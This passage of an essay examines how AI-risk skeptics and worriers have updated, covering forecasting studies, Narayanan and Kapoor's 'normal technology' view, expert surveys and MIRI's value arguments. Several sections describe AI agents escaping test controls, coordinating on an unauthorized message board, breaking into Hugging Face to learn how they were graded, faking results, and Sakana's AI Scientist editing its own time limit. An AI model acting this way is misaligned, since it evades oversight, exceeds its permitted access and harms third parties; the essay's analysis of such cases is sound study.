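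The less worried group made the larger mistakes about AI, which looks bad for the skeptics. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of some climate technologies. When the institute compared individuals, it found no clear link between how accurately they had forecast the past three years and how likely they thought extinction was.

There may have been too few questions to detect a weak relationship, and only a handful were about AI. The lack of a relationship would also make sense if the two camps mostly disagree about what a very capable AI would do, as they did in the institute's 2023 debate, because forecasts about olympiad medals don't test that.

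## Doubting the danger, not the ability

An underestimate of AI's abilities, like the one in the 2022 tournament, doesn't by itself show that someone is wrong to doubt the danger. A person can doubt AI's abilities, its danger, both or neither, and different evidence bears on each position.

### Four combinations

Ajeya Cotra thinks AI is both capable and dangerous. She was one of three researchers who investigated July's break-in at Hugging Face with METR. Afterwards she wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). She wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Her view would look less plausible if progress stalled, or if agents became more capable for years while such incidents became rarer.

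Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already be here, but he doesn't think AI is dangerous. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films, and compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. The behavior of capable AI systems could provide evidence against his view.

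Gary Marcus doubts AI's ability but still fears it will cause harm, though not extinction. He would have less reason to doubt its ability if systems became more reliable. The cyberattack he predicted for 2025 is evidence for his fears.

Yann LeCun doubts both the ability and the danger. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that engineers can build guardrails into the machines that do. Evidence of either ability or danger could therefore count against his position.

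### What a passed test can refute

When a model passes a test that a capability skeptic said it would fail, the skeptic was wrong, but the result doesn't count against a risk skeptic like Kaplan, whose argument never depended on the model failing.

Many people doubted both that AI would become capable and that capable AI would be dangerous. If the first doubt turns out to be wrong, they may still be right not to worry, but only if the second is correct. Andrew Ng and François Chollet are in roughly this position, with Ng now relying on engineers to fix the faults and Chollet mainly on bottlenecks in research. These may be good reasons, but they need more scrutiny now because nobody had to examine them very hard while the machines were weak.

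### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most careful case for calm that doesn't depend on AI being weak. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe a possible catastrophe in which greater capability gives a system more power, and that power leads to people losing control. Those who fear superintelligence mostly think nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to align powerful systems with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining that power.

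Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Companies can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, install automatic stops, and give it only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people would notice a dangerous system early. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

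These skeptics expect AI's effects to take decades, and they have good historical evidence for this. Factories had electricity for nearly 40 years before it showed up in the productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. People move even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of real cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

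Competition can also reward caution. Among driverless-car companies, Waymo was known for being careful and now leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this, though four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample.

They are partly skeptics of AI's ability, since they doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who are using AI. Narayanan also rejects the label "skeptic". He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential risk is a valid worry.

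Their essay even defends moving the goalposts. Climbers often reach what looks like the summit and find that the real one is further on, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI researchers should expect the same of benchmarks. They said this in advance, which counts in their favour. But there has to be some result that would count as the real summit, or skeptics could use the same excuse to dismiss every result.

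### Checking the predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. These are the main ones.

| Prediction in 2025 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly through high-stakes work | Holding for official decisions, much less so for informal advice |
| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections | Undecided and close |
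| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | In doubt |
| A growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI | Holding, at least among programmers |
| AI will take over the work of developing AI gradually | Holding so far, though a gradual change can be fast |
| Badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business | Wrong about the leading developers |

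The best evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025 superforecasters still beat the best model, but the institute's trend line showed models catching up around the end of 2026. Some of the contest's questions aren't about politics, so even a tie wouldn't quite settle the matter.

The prediction about persuasion looks more doubtful. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions while a persuader tried to steer them toward a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded more of them than human persuaders did, even when the answer was wrong and choosing it cost them money. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were motivated amateurs, whereas the prediction is about trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said beforehand that raising money for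 charity shouldn't count, because people often give willingly. That is fair, but the remaining test is hard to run, since no ethics board would let researchers persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

Driverless taxis and Utah's prescription service both fit the prediction about high-stakes work, because they came slowly and under tight limits. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list two more recent essays that take firm positions. One, from June 2026, says AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't, a prediction that will be easy to check. The other, from August, says agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

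### The AI Futures reply

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objected mainly that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions. Hardly any of them had waited for a hospital committee to approve it. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent said they used AI at least several times a week.

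These figures show people taking advice from AI, not handing decisions over to it. But the group's main argument doesn't depend on doctors, because the users who matter in its scenario are governments, armies and, above all, AI companies. The companies face little regulation and start using their newest models at once, without the delays hospitals face.

The two sides also disagree about why driverless cars took so long. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the need for safety at each stage, which smarter AI would not remove. The AI Futures Project blames slow learning, since some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice and nothing stops future AI from learning as efficiently. Both explanations are probably partly right. The AI Futures Project also expects no sudden jump, but it remarks that Mount Everest is gradual and continuous too, "but you still wouldn't want to ski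 down it", to make the point that gradual change can still be dangerous.

The deepest disagreement is about how far ahead to look. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself so quickly that present limits stop mattering. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and say "We do not know" about what comes after it. So their essay offers little comfort to someone who thinks that world is five years away. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but argues that this is the wrong question.

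### What the authors changed

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis as a framework for how AI affects society, and called it "a very weak claim" that many readers would find almost tautological. Most failed predictions would not refute a claim that weak. The framework would still hold, for example, if a model became extremely persuasive.

However, the restatement made one claim that events could contradict: that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. In July 2026 the most serious AI incident to date happened while a company was testing an unreleased model. Narayanan and Kapoor could have defended their claim by calling the internal test a kind of deployment, but they didn't. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they wrote that they had paid too little attention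 to the dangers of development and testing and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking while remaining poor at other things.

The skeptics think their larger picture has held up. They expected warnings to arrive early and to be small enough to learn from. The agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. The skeptics say the next test is whether the outcry changes how companies behave.

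### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of their hacking skills. They then entered parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

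The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its main figures appear in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They don't seem to have been hostile to the company. AI as Normal Technology explains that they wanted to find out how the test was grading them.

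Outsiders still don't know everything. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months, but OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to one week. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found it "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators didn't catch it lying but, according to Mother Jones, weren't confident they would have.

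July's break-in wasn't a complete surprise either. In May, METR published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by leaving test environments and others by faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and Meta have since reported smaller cases of their own.

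### Did the agents do what they were told?

A common argument for not worrying is that a computer does only what someone tells it to do. LeCun applied this argument to July's incident, telling Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the incidents "totally preventable".

OpenAI disagrees about the agents. In its August account, it said that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Nobody had asked them to enter another company's computers. LeCun may mean that they were trying to score well on a test, as their makers had trained them to do, and if so he has a point. But this is close to what Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell warned about in 2016. An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still do something that a human employee would go to prison for.

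Others blamed the companies. Bloomberg's editors, in The Korea Times, traced the incidents to oversight and engineering flaws that companies could correct with known security practices. They said AI-assisted hackers had so far used traditional methods, only faster or with more sophistication. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July statement "very obviously a PR announcement first". The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that talk of what AI might decide to do distracts from what its makers are choosing to do now.

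All of this may be true and still not be reassuring. If a chemical plant poisons a river because somebody neglected a valve, learning that the accident was preventable doesn't help the people downstream. Companies are competing to build AI quickly, and their carelessness is one of the reasons people fear it. Forlini reports that LeCun thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. She adds that an OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week, and called it one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree about the companies but draw opposite conclusions about the danger. That makes sense only if LeCun expects the companies to improve, or expects that no system they build will be capable enough for a leak to matter.

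Narayanan and Kapoor are between the two camps. They say known methods would have prevented July's incident, which supports LeCun, but that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem. They expect it to get harder as agents improve, since a container that holds this year's model may not hold next year's. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and would put extra money into control before alignment. The AI Futures Project had argued a year earlier that control without alignment would not be enough. July's events don't settle that disagreement, because OpenAI hadn't used the controls that were available.

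### How alarming behaviour comes to seem ordinary

Scott Alexander's September 2024 essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* discussed two incidents that had caused a brief stir. Sakana's AI Scientist had edited its own code to get around a time limit, and OpenAI's first reasoning model had solved a hacking exercise by exploiting a fault in the exercise's setup. Both incidents sounded like the start of an AI disaster but had mundane explanations.

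Alexander suspected that the AI effect would extend to alarming behaviour, which would seem ordinary once machines did it. An AI would lie, escape or threaten somebody, and each time the details would look too technical or too silly to be what people had feared.

The dull explanations are often correct, though. The 2024 exercise was faulty, and the model harmed nobody. Someone who stops worrying on learning this may be thinking clearly, so their calm proves nothing by itself. A better test of the explanation is whether its predictions hold. If the trouble came from quirks of badly built tests, it should have stayed inside them. In 2026 it spread to other companies' computers, so people who relied on that explanation in 2024 should rely on it less.

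Engineers have made this mistake before. After early space shuttle flights, NASA found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because the shuttle survived each time, NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed in 1986 and destroyed *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers had reasonable explanations for each flight, but they treated every survival as evidence of safety when it was partly luck.

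In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander described a similar habit in arguments about what AI could become. He wrote that skeptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if companies "magically" got billions of dollars of computing power and "magically" made models a thousand times larger, and that companies then did both by ordinary means. Platformer's late-July column *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied.

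### Who had named such conduct in advance

Hardly any of the public skeptics had said that an agent breaking out of a test would worry them. LeCun, Ng and Kaplan had not, so they are rated "never promised concern" on this point. The conditions skeptics gave for worrying were nearly all abilities, such as driving, reasoning or matching a cat's intelligence.

The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study came closer, because they agreed to questions about AI that seeks power or avoids shutdown. July's break-in is the kind of event they had in mind, though it doesn't clearly settle any of those questions.

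Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mentions a similar case, an agent that "escapes" and makes copies of itself, as a possible route to catastrophe. They placed it under misalignment, the most speculative risk they discussed. By "speculative" they meant that nobody yet knew whether the true risk was zero. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the question. Evidence could therefore change their minds, and some of it has. They now call for urgent spending on control and think widespread hacking by agents may be possible soon. They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather deal with each specific danger in turn. The verdict for loss-of-control incidents is "became concerned". They had made no commitment to change their view on extinction, and they still hold it.

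The others made no promise, but that is a weaker defence here than it was with the benchmarks. Someone who accepts that AI is very capable, but stays calm because it will do as it is told or because people will keep it contained, is predicting how AI and its owners will behave. An agent that breaks into another company's computers, unnoticed by its developer for two months, tests that prediction in a way a mathematics score can't.

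## Skeptics who changed their minds

After July's break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor revised only one part of their view. A few other well-known skeptics have changed their views much more, most of them before any agent had carried out a break-in. Hardly any of them had said in advance what would change their minds.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton was always uneasy about superintelligence, but he used to think it was a long way off. In 2015 The New Yorker quoted him saying that he expected it no sooner than 2070, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. In May 2023 he left Google and told The New York Times that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 or more years away. His new guess was five to 20 years.

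Hinton told Wired that he had said for years that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke is funny, and that he had treated this as a litmus test. Then a Google language model explained jokes to him. He was also struck that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, even though it had perhaps a trillion connections and the human brain has 100 trillion. He concluded that the models' way of learning might be better than the brain's, whereas LeCun took a similar count as a sign that they lack something basic.

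Bengio was a more typical skeptic. In 2015 he told Popular Science that fear of AI was completely out of proportion, and that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. ChatGPT changed his mind. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years. He has since written that he had known the arguments about danger for years but hadn't taken them seriously enough, partly because researchers like to feel good about their own work.

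Bengio changed both his timeline and his view of the danger, whereas Hinton mainly changed his timeline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, including those of three Turing Award winners: 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and under 0.01 percent for LeCun.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, who warned the designers of the Winograd schemas that engineers would find tricks for them, guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Such a program, he suggested, might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he changed his opinion of chess but not of computers, telling The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

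He was still unimpressed in June 2022, when he described in The Economist how GPT-3 had answered nonsense questions. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes.

A year later he told the podcast Getting2Alpha that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come near the human mind, but now thought AI might soon eclipse people and be as incomprehensible to them as people are to cockroaches. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he was mostly distressed that people would no longer matter much. He described a long series of results, from chess to translation to conversation, and did not name any single one that had changed his mind.

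### Dylan Matthews and what he took back

In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He complained in an article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from the world's poorest people. By 2026 he found it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong, as he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot*.

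He says he was wrong to dismiss the idea that AI might prove hugely important, improve quickly and transform society. He does not think he should have adopted the worried people's exact assessment of the danger, since they disagreed among themselves then and still do. He gives no probability of catastrophe. He is now extremely skeptical of forecasts of 30 percent annual economic growth, which he would have dismissed outright in 2015.

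Matthews also says he was misled by his assumption that if AI were a serious danger, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives did sign a joint statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But he doesn't cite it as what changed his mind. He concludes that mainstream institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it.

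Matthews now puts much more trust in the people who predicted powerful AI a decade ago, citing their short-term forecasts. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected in 2024 that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. This is a good reason to trust them about AI's progress but a weaker one to trust them about extinction, since the 2022 tournament found no clear link between short-term forecasts and forecasts of extinction. Matthews discloses that he works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

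The political scientist Francis Fukuyama shared Matthews's distaste for speculation but didn't dismiss AI. He told Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that guessing where AI would lead was like asking Thomas Edison to foresee a century of uses for electricity. He also called general-purpose AI "really, really big" and expected institutions to fall further behind it than they had behind earlier technologies, so he would have very little to retract if he later became alarmed.

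### Noah Smith and the genie

Smith, an economist who writes a popular blog, argued in 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach someone how to do it. In December 2025 he wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was still "not very afraid" of superintelligence. Two months later, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, he compared living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger, and readers asked what had happened.

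His first answer was that his pet rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood. His serious answer, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, was that in 2023 he had overlooked that computer code is a language too. A language model can therefore learn to write and run programs, which lets it do much more than talk. He thinks an army of robots is still years off. He worries a little that AI could one day shut down the software in farm machinery and starve everyone, though he expects that people could get a rival AI to fix it. His main fear is that a terrorist will use AI agents to design a set of lethal viruses and get an automated laboratory to make them.

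Smith put a number on this in early 2026, in an interview with Shapira titled *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* He had previously put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and the chance that civilization would collapse at perhaps 1 percent. He now put the chance of either at about 10 percent. The tenfold rise is therefore mostly in the chance of collapse. He expects that some people would survive the virus in his scenario, and he declined to estimate the chance that they could never rebuild. He still thinks a godlike superintelligence is very unlikely to kill us. He fears the stage before it, when AI, like a genie, carries out any wish it is given.

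He arrived at 10 percent partly by questioning chatbots, whose estimates began at 1.5 percent and rose as he "badgered" them. Their answers add little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10 percent to a standard survey question about extinction, and warns that the models are probably repeating published polls of experts.

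### Opposite lessons from rogue agents

Smith told Shapira that he lowers his estimate of the danger when agents go off track. He argued that an AI that doesn't always obey is a less dependable weapon for the terrorist he has in mind, and that small disasters give people warning before a large one. He noted that the FBI began watching fertilizer purchases only after someone had made a fertilizer bomb. By this reasoning, the later break-in at Hugging Face should have reassured him a little.

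The break-in had the opposite effect on a writer who makes videos for an AI safety organization. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the writer admits to having privately doubted the extreme scenarios and scoffed at the idea that an AI being tested in a lab would decide to escape. The writer now sees serious loss of control as the default outcome, but one that society can still avoid if it responds. Paul Christiano, who was worried long before the break-in, has also become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

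Smith thinks the main danger is people who use AI to kill, and that an agent's disobedience therefore helps, while the video-maker thinks the main danger is the AI itself and sees the same disobedience as the start of the disaster.

### Whether any of them had named a condition

Hinton, with his joke test, comes closest to having said in advance what would worry him. He had told people about the test for years and was shaken when a machine passed it, but it was a test of understanding, and he hadn't said that passing it would be dangerous. In 2023 Smith posted a reason not to worry yet. When that reason no longer held, he reconsidered the question and said so publicly, as an honest person should. The video-maker had ruled out, at least in private, almost exactly what later happened.

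All of the people who changed their minds count as "became concerned", but none had published a condition for concern that was then met. Among the other cases, Hofstadter's chess test was met in the 1990s, and he withdrew it. Bengio became alarmed although nobody had built a robot with the abilities of a mouse. Matthews had never said what AI would have to do to worry him.

The conditions people state are therefore a poor guide to what will change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in a study that paid people to predict their own reactions. Smith had trouble with this even in hindsight. When asked what he would have said a year earlier, he first answered "about ten percent", then explained that he meant he would have said so if somebody had described today's agents to him.

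This should make critics somewhat more forgiving of a skeptic who stays calm after a condition is met, since Bengio dropped his comparison just as freely when he became more worried, and nobody accuses him of cheating. But Bengio explained what had changed his mind, and critics can fairly ask skeptics to do the same. Smith now says more clearly than most what would change his estimate. He told Shapira that it would fall if somebody showed him that a super-virus is very hard to engineer, or that agents are very hard to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and would rise if he learned of another way for AI to kill people.

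### People who became less worried

Some people have moved the other way. *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, published in The Fulcrum, is by someone who once thought regulators should mainly guard against unlikely catastrophes and now worries more that people will miss out on benefits AI can already provide. Someone could change priorities in this way without thinking catastrophe any less likely.

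Others have lowered their estimates. Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting study did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. That reason looks weaker in the United States now that the government's main agreement with the companies is voluntary. People who have become calmer since then point out that AI learns from human writing and seems to absorb human wishes from it. They also point out that many companies share the market, so none is likely to become too powerful to govern, and that the public increasingly dislikes AI, which makes it easier to restrict. A few were persuaded by the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that creating new knowledge takes a kind of creativity that today's methods don't produce. The Riemann proof counts against that argument, but the argument could still be right because Alpöge had a part in the proof.

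Bengio has at different times become more worried and less worried. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" because of his research on a safer design, an AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. He still thought the companies' current approach was dangerous.

### What a list of converts can prove

A list of skeptics who changed their minds is a biased sample, because people who read about the Hugging Face break-in, thought it over and stayed as calm as before rarely write about it. There are exceptions. Pinker wrote a long essay in November. Jerry Kaplan told Mounk that he couldn't categorically rule out extinction by AI but that the break-in hadn't made it a serious worry. When Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan whether something far more shocking could change his mind, Narayanan replied that he already expected "way, way crazier things".

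Worried people can be just as unrepresentative. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent and another at 10 percent or more. Palisade says it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

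Skeptics who changed their minds are still useful for their arguments, which anyone can examine. Hinton's point about the brain, for example, doesn't depend on how many others changed their minds. But a better way to learn how overall opinion is changing is to ask a large group the same question repeatedly, including people who have nothing new to say. AI Impacts has done this with AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that its latest survey closed in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026. For the question in the table, researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

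| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it started | about 50% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | 10% | – |

The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and show how far a self-selected group can differ from the field. Their median was ten times the researchers' median in 2023, a gap that the organizers' slight change in wording can hardly explain.

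The researchers' median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a median can jump from one to the other when a few answers change. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. In 2024 the figure was 51 percent, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

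The researchers changed their timelines more. In 2022 they gave even odds that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. By the end of 2024 they had moved that date up to 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, however, their date was 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals to take the survey, but only about one in ten replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply than others, or less likely. Staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the Riemann proof and the break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody knows how much those events changed researchers' views. Because different people answer each time, the survey can show that researchers as a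 group have become more worried, but not how many of them changed their minds.

In late 2025 MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the panel judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cause that much damage. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that whether they put the chance of extinction at 2 percent or 50 percent.

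## Whether the same charge applies to those who warn of catastrophe

Few skeptics said in advance what would make them worry, and people who warn of catastrophe have seldom said what would make them worry less. But several of the people who warn of catastrophe have changed their arguments or published forecasts that look wrong, so we can see how they respond when events seem to go against them.

### What would reassure them

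People who already worry about catastrophe can name events that would make them worry less. The best examples come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, because the organizers asked for them. The concerned participants expected their estimates of the risk to fall sharply if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, or if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. Nobody has announced such a solution, and Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, has become more worried.

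Outside the study, conditions are harder to find. Anthropic's 2023 "Core Views on AI Safety" described an optimistic scenario in which existing training methods are already nearly good enough, but the company didn't name a result that would show we are in that scenario.

Reassurance also tends to arrive late, because the study's questions about dangerous abilities can't be answered "no" until their deadlines around 2030.

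### Whether AI would know what we want

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that they own an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so they pick out their mother from a photograph and ask for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every correction leaves another gap, and Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

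GPT-4 would know that you wanted her alive. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think alignment easier than they had. This is the Matthew Barnett who bet Bryan Caplan about exams. He separated three things that people often run together:

- understanding human values
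- being able to state them openly, so that someone can describe an outcome and learn whether it is good or bad
- caring about them

Barnett agreed that MIRI's writers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He also agreed that GPT-4 might not care about those values. But he argued that MIRI's writers had treated stating the values as a separate hard problem, and that GPT-4 could state them nearly as well as an ordinary person.

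The early texts he collected support both sides. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". A chatbot given the same task would probably stop when the cauldron was full.

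On the other side, MIRI's technical agenda warned that it was "not sufficient to develop a system intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals". In 2013 MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote that programmers' mistakes would keep driving a superintelligence "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". Not everyone at MIRI expected a tidy machine with a hand-written goal, either. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", which would be very different from a system designed for safety from the start.

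In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his story saying it was about how much information a system's preferences would have to include before anyone could safely give it power, and had never been about what an AI could understand. He pointed out that the story doesn't contain an AI. He is right about his story, but that doesn't answer what Soares said about the broom.

Barnett's strongest evidence is that AI came to handle language very well before it could match people at science. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect this. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Machines now handle English very well but don't control the Earth. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar mistake about chess, when he took skill at the game as a sign that nearly all other abilities would come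 with it. The order matters because researchers can check other systems' plans with a system that judges outcomes well but isn't yet dangerous.

Barnett later restated his claim more simply, saying that many people around 2015 expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. Chatbots still do, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how a test was grading them behaved more like the AI people had expected. The same models could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. So the events since 2023 are good evidence both that models can state human values, as Barnett argued, and that this isn't enough, as MIRI argued.

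The condition is "partly met", since AI can do much of what the early writers described as difficult, but they had never said this would reassure them. Bensinger admitted he was surprised, while Yudkowsky has mostly denied that there was anything to revise. One reviewer on the forum LessWrong wrote that early critics had attacked Barnett for claims he hadn't made, and Barnett conceded that careless wording had contributed to the misunderstanding.

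### From a sudden takeoff to a gradual one

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described an AI that improves suddenly, gains a decisive lead over everyone else and uses it to pursue a goal that its makers specified badly. In a 2019 essay, "A shift in arguments for AI risk", Tom Adamczewski pointed out that newer arguments had dropped parts of this story.

Christiano had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 percent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. In 2019 he described people gradually handing decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, until nobody can take control back. Other writers worried mainly that people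 would misuse AI, or that it would make war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski thought these newer arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the older arguments for AI catastrophe in a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He saw little reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He also doubted that engineers would build a powerful mind first and give it a goal afterward, because training shapes abilities and behaviour together. For example, a company wouldn't consider its cleaning robot finished if it kept smashing vases. Garfinkel still thought the danger deserved more research than it was getting.

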